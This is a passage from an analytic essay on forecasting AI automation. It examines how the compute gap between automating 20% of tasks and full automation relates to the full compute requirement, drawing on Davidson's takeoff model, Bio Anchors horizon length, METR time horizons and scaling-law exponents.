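The analysis so far assumes that AI has not yet reached partial automation. Suppose instead that AI reaches 20% automation with a training run of 1e28 effective FLOP. The partial requirement is then known, so the gap is 2 OOMs if full automation needs 1e30, 5 if it needs 1e33 and 8 if it needs 1e36. Each additional OOM in the full requirement adds exactly one OOM to the gap, a slope of 1. This holds for every forecaster, including one who previously thought the gap was the same at every requirement.

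Once the compute requirement for partial automation is known, the lower end of the gap is fixed, so easier full automation trivially means a smaller gap. That relationship is no longer evidence about whether hard tasks tend to need much more compute than easy ones. The variance formula from the previous section gives the same answer, because observing the partial requirement reveals the shared factor and leaves only the hard-task factor uncertain.

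In practice we would measure the partial requirement with some error. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 OOM and the hard-task factor has one of 2 OOMs, the formula gives a slope of 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. An error that large is quite likely, for two reasons.

Estimating the gap from a current AI system requires converting its training compute to the equivalent with 2020 algorithms, and the result depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Davidson reports that algorithmic efficiency mostly doubles every one to two years in the specific domains where it has been measured, but he assumes a doubling every 2.5 years for training AGI. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, doubling every year multiplies effective compute by 64, while doubling every 2.5 years multiplies it by about 5. The same training run therefore gives two estimates of the compute needed for partial automation,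 about 1.1 orders of magnitude apart. If the forecaster takes the requirement for full automation from Bio Anchors, which already assumes 2020 algorithms, the two estimates of the gap differ by the same amount.

The second is thinking time, which can substitute for a larger training run. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If AI reaches the 20% mark by thinking for a long time, its training run will be smaller than Davidson's partial requirement. Comparing that run with a full requirement that assumes no extra thinking time overstates the gap. Davidson guesses that thinking time could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. An error of that size could be a large part of a 4-OOM gap.

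### What a lower 20% mark says about the gap

We can try this kind of inference before AI reaches 20% automation. An early 2025 update of Davidson's model started from an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI R&D, with a central value of 2.5%. This estimate was based on indirect evidence, mainly tests of research engineering and interviews with AI researchers. The update put the effective compute of these systems at around 1e27 FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms.

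It then added the FTM's standard distances, 2 OOMs from 1% to 20% and 4 more from 20% to 100%. If AI at 1e27 can do 2.5% of tasks, the 20% mark is a little over 1 OOM away, at about 2e28, and full automation is 4 OOMs above that, at about 2e32. The model's central estimate for full automation had been 1e36, nearly 4 OOMs higher.

The gap in this calculation stayed at 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) while the compute requirement for full automation fell from 1e36 to 2e32. That looks like a rejection of Davidson's assumption that the gap shrinks as the requirement falls. He puts the gap at 3 OOMs for a requirement of 1e33, so the update arguably should have used a smaller gap.

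Easy tasks have turned out to need less compute than expected, but a forecaster who learns this should not necessarily expect a smaller gap between partial and full automation. His estimates don't apply directly, because they give the gap for someone who learns the full requirement. If the shared factor and the hard-task factor are independent, a low partial requirement is evidence only about the shared factor. The hard-task factor is still 4 orders of magnitude on average, so the expected gap is too. The same forecaster would expect a smaller gap on hearing from a reliable source that *full* automation needs only 2e32, since part of that surprise would probably be due to the hardest tasks.

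A forecaster who thinks the gap is independent of the full requirement should raise their estimate of the gap when the partial requirement turns out to be low. The partial requirement can be low either because the full requirement is low or because the gap is wide, so a low value makes both more likely. The table shows what three forecasters should conclude when the 20% mark turns out to be 2e28 instead of 1e32. All of them start with a full requirement of 1e36 and a gap of 4 OOMs. For the second row, I assume normal distributions with standard deviations of 3 OOMs for the full requirement and 2 OOMs for the gap.

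| Belief beforehand | Revised full requirement | Revised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap is independent of the partial requirement | 2e32 | 4.0 |
| Gap is independent of the full requirement | about 3e33 | 5.1 |
| Full requirement is independent of the partial requirement | 1e36 | 7.7 |

So the update's much lower full requirement follows only if a forecaster accepts the first row or something close to it. That row is compatible with a slope of 0.5 on the full requirement, which the two-factor model gives when the factors are equally uncertain. Keeping the gap at 4 OOMs was therefore consistent with Davidson's assumption, although the numbers seem inconsistent with it.

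The result is also much more sensitive to the gap than to the estimate of what share of tasks AI could do. Raising that estimate from 1% to 10% lowers the compute needed for full automation from 1e33 to about 3e31, or 1.5 OOMs. Varying the gap across Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs raises it from 2e29 to 2e36, or 7 OOMs. The update did try other distances in its conservative scenario, which combined 1% with 8 OOMs between 1% and 100% and put full automation at 1e35, and in its aggressive scenario, which combined 10% with 4.5 OOMs.

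Another problem with inferring the economy's requirements from AI R&D is that the FTM assumes R&D is easier to automate than the economy as a whole. Davidson suggests, for example, that AI able to automate 20% of economic tasks might already automate 40% of R&D tasks. On that assumption, AI that can do 2.5% of AI R&D could do less than 2.5% of all cognitive work, and both marks for the whole economy would be higher than the update's figures.

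### Whether AI has passed 20% since 2022

The second premise of the upper bound was safe to assume in 2022. Whether it still is depends on the share of cognitive work that AI could readily do now. That share is hard to observe, and the available proxies don't show whether it has passed 20%.

Revenue is the easiest proxy to find, but it is also the easiest to misread because it measures use rather than capability. Many organisations don't prioritise adopting AI, even for tasks where they could do so profitably within a year.

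Customers also pay less for AI than the work is worth, possibly much less if suppliers compete. If AI companies collected five cents for each dollar of human work their systems could replace, full adoption at the 20% mark would bring in $500 billion a year, the figure that Davidson associated with 1%. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI is still below 20%. Revenue can also overstate automation, because some of it comes from tasks that nobody did in 2020.

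The share of AI R&D that AI can do is a better guide in one respect. AI developers know the technology and have strong reasons to adopt it quickly, so their actual use of AI should be closer to their potential use. But in Davidson's example, AI might have to be able to do about 40% of R&D tasks before it could do 20% of tasks in the economy, so finding that AI can do 20% of the R&D at an AI company would not show that the wider economy had reached that level.

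The simulation's rejection rule still holds for 2022, because later progress doesn't change what that year's systems could do. But a simulation that starts in 2025 or later can't reuse the rule unchanged. The 2025 update's range of 1% to 10% of AI R&D already spans the 5% limit, so a forecaster who accepts that range would reject draws that may well be right.

A better rule would keep the draws that match what AI can do, whatever that is, and reject those that put it too high or too low. This changes the inference a good deal. Suppose that AI at 1e27 can do between 1% and 10% of all tasks, which puts the 20% mark between about 3e27 and 1e29. Return to the forecaster with the even spread of gaps and three equally likely full requirements:

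| Evidence | Average gap at 1e30 | At 1e33 | At 1e36 | Odds on the three requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% mark is above 1e27 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 14%, 36%, 50% |
| 20% mark is between 3e27 and 1e29 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% |

The slope is now close to 1 over the whole range, although nobody has yet seen AI do 20% of the work. The odds of the three full requirements have also reversed. While AI could do almost nothing, its failures were evidence against a low full requirement. Once it can do a few per cent of the work, a full requirement of 1e36 implies a gap of at least 7 OOMs, which makes it the least likely of the three.

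Repeated measurements could show how quickly the share of tasks rises with compute, as well as locate the 20% mark. Suppose the share follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve against the logarithm of compute. Going from 20% to 99% would then take about 3.6 times as many OOMs as going from 1% to 5%. If the earlier rise took 2 OOMs, for example, the later one would take about 7.2. The measured rate would therefore be evidence about the gap that doesn't depend on any estimate of how much compute full automation needs.

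The choice of 99% matters because a logistic curve never reaches 100%. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes a similar assumption for AI R&D in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where increasingly capable AI approaches full automation without ever completing it. On such a curve the gap to 100% is infinite, so Davidson's "about 100%" has to mean a specific percentage below 100%. If going from 20% to 99% takes 4 OOMs, going from 20% to 99.9% takes about 5.5.

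Using a logistic curve also means assuming that its top half mirrors its bottom half, which is the point in dispute. A forecaster could measure the compute needed for the easier tasks in Moravec's landscape perfectly and still be wrong about the hardest ones, if those need a kind of training that takes more compute.

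## Training costs that fall only on the hardest tasks

The limits of current AI don't explain why the gap should keep widening above 1e36 FLOP. To explain that, Davidson needs a reason based on the tasks themselves. His main one, which he also gives for the "medium correlation" in his simulations, is the compute needed for training. The hardest tasks may need "long horizon" training or another compute-intensive method that the easiest fifth can do without. A high compute requirement for full automation therefore suggests a wide gap, while a low one suggests that the hardest tasks don't need this extra compute.

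The argument works only if this extra training compute accounts for much of our uncertainty about how much compute full automation needs, and only if the easiest fifth of tasks can be automated without it.

### Horizon length

The idea of a training horizon comes from Bio Anchors. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report's formal title, multiplies three numbers:

training compute = compute per second of model time × horizon length × number of examples

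A second of model time is as much experience as a person gets in a second, regardless of how fast the chips process it. Horizon length is the average amount of that experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The number of examples grows with model size. Cotra sets it at 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8 in her worked example, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network.

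Predicting text has a very short horizon because each word immediately shows how good the prediction was, while running a company has a long one because years may pass before anyone knows whether a decision was good. Horizon length depends on more than the duration of the task, since noisy or infrequent feedback also lengthens it, as do situations that are rare but important. A month-long project could have a short horizon if reliable feedback arrived every minute.

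The worked example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model with 3 billion parameters that performs 1e11 FLOP per second. The formula for the number of training examples gives about 6.5e10. Training therefore takes 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10, or roughly 2e25 FLOP. With a horizon of one second, the same model would need 3,600 times less compute.

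So each extra OOM of horizon length costs an OOM of compute. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Her median requirements for transformative AI, assuming a model with roughly the computing power of a brain, reflect this:

| Horizon | Median length | Median training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
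| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

(Each horizon is about 1,000 times longer than the one above it, so the formula alone would raise the requirement by 3 OOMs per row. Her rounded medians rise by 3.5.)

Suppose the easiest fifth of tasks needs only short-horizon training, with a model of the same size. The partial requirement is then 1e31 in every row, and the gap due to horizon length is 0, 3.5 or 7 OOMs. Each extra OOM in the full requirement from a longer horizon widens the gap by one OOM, so the slope is 1. The slope over all sources of uncertainty is lower, because model size and other shared factors raise or lower both requirements together.

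*Takeoff speeds report* works through two cases. If the easier tasks need a horizon of 10 seconds and full automation needs one month, the ratio between the horizons is about 260,000, which Davidson rounds to 5 OOMs. If the horizons are one second and one year, the ratio is about 30 million, or 7.5 OOMs. Both cases assume that the AI for the hard tasks is at least as large as the AI for the easy ones. Davidson expects 20% automation to need more than a second and full automation to need less than a year, so his "extremely tentative" conclusion is a gap of more than 5 OOMs.

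### Which tasks would pay the extra cost

Cotra thought short-horizon training could probably automate more than 5% of human labour, or make it far more efficient. Her examples include customer service calls, scheduling, copy-editing, routine code and repetitive manual work in factories. This work divides into short pieces, and developers can specify good training data or a training environment for it. For example, to automate customer service, they could train a model to predict what human agents said in recorded calls, then improve it using customers' ratings.

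But 5% is well short of 20%. If the last few tasks in the easiest 20% need a one-hour horizon and full automation needs a one-month horizon, horizon length contributes 2.9 orders of magnitude to the gap rather than 5.

She argues that the hardest work may require long horizons because AI that can replace an arbitrary worker has to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models is the better learner.

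Cotra also listed ways to avoid this. Human overseers can reward actions they expect to help later, as parents reward homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

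Long examples might also make up only a small part of the training. If 1% of examples need a one-year horizon and the rest need 10 seconds, the average horizon is a little under four days. Including the hard tasks then raises training compute by 4.5 OOMs over training on 10-second examples alone, compared with 6.5 if every example lasted a year. The average horizon depends heavily on how quickly examples become rarer as they get longer. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed fraction of the examples goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

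All of these shortcuts reduce the compute needed to automate the hardest tasks and leave the compute needed for easy ones roughly unchanged. They therefore lower both the requirement for full automation and the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson assumes that the requirement and the gap move together in this way.

But full automation could need relatively little compute even if its hardest tasks require training with very long horizons. In Cotra's "Genome Anchor", training has a horizon of years, but the model has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Her median for this case is 3e33 FLOP, less than for an ordinary network with medium horizons. She doubted, however, that researchers could soon design such a compact model.

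*Takeoff speeds report* gives horizon length a weight of only 2 out of 5 as evidence about the gap. Davidson calls the concept's usefulness debatable, and he doesn't know whether AI at the 20% mark would have a very different horizon from AI that can do everything. He gives it more weight when full automation needs a very large amount of compute, because he would then be convinced that full automation needs long horizons but would still expect short horizons to produce a lot of economic value. In a footnote to his summary, Davidson says he thinks he overestimated the correlations between his simulation's inputs.

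### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson's other example in *Takeoff speeds report* compares two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2e23 FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, had 117 million parameters and took about 1e19 FLOP, which is 4.3 OOMs less. GPT-1 learned mainly by predicting text, while AlphaStar relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. Davidson reasons that if text prediction is enough to automate some jobs but others need RL with a model of similar size, the compute gap should exceed 4 OOMs.

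The two systems differ in several other ways. AlphaStar probably had a longer horizon, so adding this example's 4 OOMs to the 5 or 7.5 from horizon length would count some of the same compute twice. Its training data were also noisier, and DeepMind trained it in a league of competing versions of itself.

The comparison also holds size constant but not skill. AlphaStar beat professional players after 400,000 years of play, by Cotra's count, while GPT-1 could not do any human job. Part of the difference in training compute comes from reaching a professional standard, and the compute gap should include that compute for easy tasks as well as hard ones.

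Davidson suspected that RL systems generally take several OOMs more compute than language models of the same size, and suggested that someone check. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) provides a partial check. Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. For a given compute budget, the best model was consistently smaller than it would be for predicting text or images, in some cases by several OOMs. A model of a given size therefore needs more compute in RL. They attribute this to longer horizons, but note that differences in network architecture could also contribute.

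### Does cost rise in proportion to length?

Hilton and colleagues also varied horizon length directly, in a toy task where a network labels handwritten digits and earns an immediate reward for each correct label. They changed the learning algorithm so that it credited each answer with the rewards that followed over a longer or shorter period, from 1 step to 256. Since the digits are unrelated, the later rewards only add noise, and the experiment measures how much extra training is needed to learn despite that noise. A longer horizon mostly changed the constant multiplier in the relationship between compute and the best model size, and had little effect on the exponent. This fits Bio Anchors, which treats horizon length as a multiplier.

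But the multiplier was not proportional to the horizon. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the result, divides the number of samples into two parts, one that depends on the task but not on the horizon, and one that grows in proportion to the horizon. The fixed part makes a large difference to Davidson's comparison of 10-second and one-month horizons. If the two parts are equal at a horizon of one hour, going from 10 seconds to a month multiplies the samples by about 730, or 2.9 OOMs, compared with 5.4 under strict proportionality. If they are equal at one day, the factor is only 31, or 1.5 OOMs. At horizons well beyond the one where the two parts are equal, doubling the horizon still roughly doubles the number of samples. The digit experiment can't show where the two parts are equal for real work.

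It also leaves out the extra compute that training with infrequent rewards may need, which could have the opposite effect. Every digit brought its own reward, but a month-long project might bring only one, at the end. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) studies agents that take many actions and receive a reward of 1 or 0 when they finish. It argues that developers should adjust the length of training attempts to what the agent can currently do, rather than always allow the maximum. If that works, much of the training for long tasks can take place on shorter attempts.

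### Time horizons since 2019

METR's time-horizon measurements provide evidence from full-scale systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model's training examples were.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that AI fails at long tasks because developers train it mostly on short ones. It guesses that training is perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Developers can't have a model practise a long task, such as founding a company, a billion times. Claude's failures in a Pokémon game fit this explanation. Anthropic's model wandered for hours through levels that a person could finish in minutes, forgot where it was and got stuck in loops. People usually do better on a hard task if they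 spend more time on it, but extra time doesn't help an AI with a task beyond its horizon.

Models evidently gained some ability on longer tasks from general training on short ones. If long tasks strictly required equally long training examples, time horizons should have stayed very short until developers started training on long tasks. Instead, in the trend that METR first reported, they doubled about every seven months from 2019, and for most of that period developers relied mainly on next-word prediction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes for a 50% success rate. A person can read several hundred words in that time, but most of the training for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave feedback on every word or part of a word.

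Progress has been faster since 2024. METR suggested, in a passage AI Futures Project quotes, that this is because developers began to use RL that rewards a model for finishing a task. METR thought this might lengthen time horizons more efficiently than pretraining, the initial stage of mostly next-word prediction, but that the gain could be a one-time one. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

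The time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in roughly three years, a factor of about 270, or 2.4 OOMs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, which would add 3.1 OOMs over the same period. The time horizon thus grew by about 0.8 OOMs for each OOM of effective compute. That is surprisingly close to proportional, but it doesn't confirm the Bio Anchors formula, in which a longer horizon requires compute on top of what a larger model requires. If horizon length had used up 2.4 of the 3.1 OOMs, only a factor of 4 or 5 would remain for every other improvement. General scaling may also have produced most of the gain, with no additional compute needed for length.

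These measurements mostly concern software tasks with clear success criteria, where RL is easiest to apply. We can't infer from them whether the same training would work for a month of management or scientific research.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

If long tasks need their own training compute, it should show up in the compute developers use for RL. RL compute has risen quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that it increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and similarly from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

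The effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute on total training compute depends on RL's starting share. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. If it starts out equal to pretraining compute, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger, or about 0.7 OOMs. The growth figures alone therefore don't show whether RL has added a little or a lot to total training compute. Developers also use RL on short maths and coding problems, so not all of the added compute is for long tasks.

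RL's share of training compute may well keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a scaling law to pretraining and RL and extrapolated it to larger budgets. The most efficient share for RL rose with total compute. But the amount of RL a model needs depends on its pretraining. Models with better pretraining scored higher for the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster as RL compute increased. More efficient pretraining would therefore reduce the compute needed for easy tasks and part of the extra compute needed for hard ones.

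More RL compute might also not be enough to automate the hardest tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* models the success rate as an S-shaped curve that levels off at a maximum. If the maximum for some group of tasks is below the success rate employers need, no amount of compute will reach that rate with that training method. The essay *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* expresses doubt that RL and similar methods can produce transformative AI on their own, and cites a claim that RL with automatically checkable answers adds no new abilities. Time horizons have since grown to 16 hours or more, which makes an early stall less plausible, although this doesn't show how much of the growth came from RL.

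The compute needed for training could also level off as tasks get longer. AI Futures Project points out that people manage long projects by planning, organising and learning new skills as they go, and a model that mastered these abilities could apply them to projects of any length. On this view, extending a time horizon from one second to one day takes more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years, although both are increases of about five orders of magnitude. If so, longer horizons could widen the compute gap only up to a limit.

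### If long tasks are cheaper than expected

There is little evidence that AI needs year-long examples to learn a year-long task. A forecaster who assumed this in 2020 should lower their estimates of both the compute needed for full automation and the gap between partial and full automation. The effect on the slope depends on how much uncertainty remains about the extra training compute.

Suppose the easiest fifth of tasks needs the short horizon, full automation is equally likely to need each of the horizons listed, and shared factors add uncertainty with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude. The slope is again the hard-task factor's share of the total variance.

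| Belief about full automation | Average extra cost of the hardest tasks | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Short, medium or long horizon, cost proportional to length | 3.0 OOMs | 0.60 |
| Short or medium horizon, cost proportional to length | 1.5 OOMs | 0.36 |
| Short, medium or long horizon, half an OOM of cost per OOM of length | 1.5 OOMs | 0.27 |
| Length adds no cost | 0 | 0 |

From the first row down, the expected requirement and the expected gap fall by the same amount, as Davidson's argument implies. But the slope also falls, because shared factors then account for more of the remaining uncertainty.

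Lower average training compute doesn't have to reduce the slope. If the evidence lowered the estimates for all three horizons in the first row by the same number of OOMs, the uncertainty would be unchanged and the slope would still be 0.60. The record since 2019 is evidence mainly against the possibilities that require the most compute, which suggests a somewhat lower slope. It doesn't justify the last row, because METR can't yet reliably measure how models do on tasks that take people weeks or months.

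Other features besides horizon length could also raise the training compute needed for the hardest tasks. *Takeoff speeds report* mentions tasks with few human demonstrations to learn from, tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, and tasks that require skills to transfer from simulation to the real world. Some jobs, such as driving, also need very high reliability. Any of these could mean that the last tasks need a lot of training compute even if their length adds none, and uncertainty about them would keep the slope above zero.

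## Efficiency differences that affect every task

A forecaster can accept that the hardest tasks need extra training compute and still expect much the same compute gap between partial and full automation, however much compute full automation needs. This makes sense if most of our uncertainty comes from efficiency differences that affect every task. A low requirement for full automation would then mostly reflect how efficient neural networks are in general, which lowers the requirement for partial automation too.

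For example, if networks learn every task ten times more efficiently than Davidson assumed, the compute required falls from 1e32 to 1e31 FLOP for partial automation and from 1e36 to 1e35 FLOP for full automation, so the gap stays at 4 OOMs.

### How much computation matches a brain

Bio Anchors starts from the computation of the human brain, and nobody knows how closely an artificial network has to match it. One reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* would not be surprised if 1% of the brain's synapses were enough, and gives three possible reasons. Artificial networks may have less noise than brains, they run serial steps faster, and they learn by backpropagation, a method that calculates how each connection should change to reduce the error. These reasons apply equally to every kind of task, from data entry to scientific research.

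Training compute would fall by a larger factor than network size. In Cotra's formula, the number of training examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A network with 1% of the parameters needs about 40 times fewer examples, and if it also performs 1% of the computation per second, training takes 100 × 40 = 4,000 times less compute, a reduction of 3.6 OOMs. If the networks for easy and hard tasks shrink in the same proportion, their training requirements become 1e28.4 and 1e32.4, still 4 OOMs apart.

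This makes the case for independence quite strong, because modest uncertainty about the brain produces large uncertainty about the full requirement. A standard deviation of 1 OOM in network size becomes 1.8 OOMs in training compute, and 2 OOMs become 3.6. If the hard-task factor has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, which is not small, the variance formula gives a slope of 0.55 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

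The brain estimate is a shared factor only for a forecaster who uses it for both requirements. A forecaster might instead extrapolate the partial requirement from language models and use the brain only to estimate the full requirement. If a network much smaller than a brain can do copy-editing, then learning that matching a brain takes little compute is weak evidence about how much compute copy-editing needs. This forecaster would lower only the full requirement, so the brain estimate would act as a hard-task factor.

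### Constants and exponents

Davidson's framework treats every algorithmic improvement as a multiplier on compute, and the multiplier is the same for small and large training runs. Not all improvements work like this. Researchers measure how well a model predicts its data by its loss, which is lower for better predictions, and they often find that loss falls with training compute *C* along a power law:

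loss − irreducible loss = (*K* / *C*)^α

The irreducible loss is the part that no amount of training removes. *K* sets how much compute the model needs to reach a given loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly further compute pays off. An algorithm that divides *K* by ten reaches every loss with a tenth of the compute, which is the tenfold saving above. An algorithm that raises α saves more in large runs than in small ones, so it saves more on the full requirement than on the partial one. With both savings in OOMs,

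new gap = old gap − (saving at the full requirement − saving at the partial requirement)

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found a difference in exponents between two network designs used in speech recognition. The networks were trained on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. One design was the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, and the other was the transformer, which is behind most current language models. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but its exponent was 0.167, compared with 0.197 for the transformer. The irreducible loss was the same for both. To halve the rest of the loss, the LSTM needed 63.5 times as much compute and the transformer 33.7 times as much.

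Davidson's reviewer puts the point where the two lines cross at 3.5e18 FLOP. Above it, the two designs reach the same loss when

LSTM compute / 3.5e18 = (transformer compute / 3.5e18)^1.18

where 1.18 is the ratio of the exponents. The reviewer's complaint in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is that a plain multiplier understates algorithmic progress. Between a run of 1e24 FLOP and one of 1e36, the transformer's advantage grows by a further factor of about 150. Three advances of this kind before full automation would add up to a factor of several million, and the reviewer thinks one every five to ten years is a reasonable expectation.

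Under the same equation, a better algorithm narrows the gap between partial and full automation. Suppose a future algorithm improves on today's as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and that today's algorithms need 1e32 FLOP for partial automation and 1e36 for full automation. The requirement for partial automation is 13.5 OOMs above the crossing point. Dividing by 1.18 gives 11.4 OOMs, so the new algorithm needs about 1e29.9 FLOP. For full automation, 17.5 OOMs become 14.8, so the requirement falls to about 1e33.3 FLOP. The gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to 3.4.

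The gap shrinks by 0.6 OOMs when the requirement falls by 2.7 OOMs, a slope of 0.23. A change of exponent shrinks every distance above the crossing point in the same proportion, so the gap stays a fixed share of the distance from that point to the full requirement, here 4 out of 17.5 OOMs. Three such advances, all with the same crossing point, would bring the full requirement down to 1e29.2 and the gap to 2.4 OOMs.

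These numbers are only an illustration. They come from extending two lines fitted to small speech models more than 13 OOMs past the point where the lines cross. They also depend on the assumption that equal loss means equal ability to do a job, and Droppo and Elibol left even the link between loss and performance on speech tasks to future work.

Because of how effective compute is defined, a method from 2026 that the experts of 2020 would have missed changes how much effective compute each physical FLOP provides, not how much effective compute 20% or full automation requires. The size of the change depends on scale. In the speech example, one physical FLOP with the new algorithm is worth about 110 with the old one at 20% automation and about 460 at full automation. A model that uses a single figure for algorithmic efficiency leaves out this extra factor of four, so it overestimates how long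 it would take to get from 20% to full automation.

If the 2020 experts *could* have found the better exponent, full automation needed less compute than we thought, and the gap was smaller too. This second kind of uncertainty is why the full requirement and the gap are correlated in a forecast.

### Which gains grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how common exponent gains are in language models. They trained an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer that lacked four improvements made since 2017, at sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from Adam, the usual training algorithm, to an older, simpler one made little difference to the exponent.

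If we apply each ratio of exponents to a 4-OOM gap, we get:

| Change of algorithm | Old and new exponent | Gap afterwards (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Any constant saving | equal | 4.0 |
| Retro to modern transformer, language | 0.089, 0.093 | 3.8 |
| LSTM to transformer, speech | 0.167, 0.197 | 3.4 |
| LSTM to transformer, language | 0.067, 0.093 | 2.9 |

Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale. Such improvements do not change the gap. They extrapolate their curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But they attribute 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute, the larger of which is the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

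The extrapolation is fragile, and the experiments behind it took three days on eight graphics processors. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves fixed at a compute level inside the tested range. The effect on the gap is less sensitive because it depends only on the ratio of the exponents, so the same 25% error puts the gap at 2.6 to 3.2 OOMs instead of 2.9.

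However, a bigger exponent gain doesn't mean a steeper slope. The two fitted curves for language cross near 1e13 FLOP, well below the runs used for the fit. Taken literally, the curves lower a full-automation requirement of 1e36 FLOP to about 1e29.6. The gap between partial and full automation narrows by 1.1 orders of magnitude while the requirement falls by 6.4, so the slope is only 0.17.

The other change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Guidance published in 2020, usually called Kaplan scaling after its first author, was to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the older rule wastes if the newer one is right. The two rules are about equally good over the range where Kaplan's team tested theirs, but above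 about 1e23 FLOP the waste grows roughly with the square root of compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer who needed 1e32 FLOP for partial automation and 1e36 for full automation under the older rule would need about 1e27 and 1e29 under the newer one, so the gap would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 100.

Experts with years to experiment would have noticed and fixed a waste of compute on that scale, so the requirements, as Davidson defines them, probably already include this gain. A forecaster who takes the requirements from extrapolated scaling laws still has to check which rule those laws assume.

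The switch to transformers also came before 2020, so it can't be counted again as progress from Davidson's baseline. His estimates depend on whether later advances are similar, and the evidence is mixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, looks at mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat these models as giving a twofold saving at every level of compute. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of a sevenfold saving at 1e22 FLOP and the other of a twentyfold saving at 1e20 FLOP. In both, the saving keeps growing with compute.

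Filtering the training data seems to have the opposite effect. According to a study that Forethought cites, it helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gains that shrink with scale widen the gap, because they lower the compute requirement for easy tasks more than for hard ones. If a method cut the compute needed by a factor of ten at 1e32 FLOP but made no difference at 1e36, the requirements would become 1e31 and 1e36, and the gap would grow from 4 to 5 OOMs.

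Forethought considers reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably the largest single source of recent progress, but there is no clean measurement of how its benefit changes with scale. The method does little for very weak models, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward its successes. This suggests that the benefit grows with scale, at least at first, but we can't infer from it how the benefit changes between 1e32 and 1e36.

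Changes to the network itself still produce both kinds of gain. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a redesigned transformer that is about 1.34 times as compute-efficient as a plain one near 1e20 FLOP. When only the core of the network grew and its first and last blocks stayed fixed, the efficiency multiplier fell below one at the largest budgets. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes a "looped" design whose loss falls faster with compute than the loss of the design it replaces. Its advantage on practical tests was largest for code, and grew with longer samples and more examples in the prompt. If that pattern holds for real work, a better exponent may help long, complicated tasks most, which would narrow the gap more than the loss curves imply.

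### How much dependence exponents add

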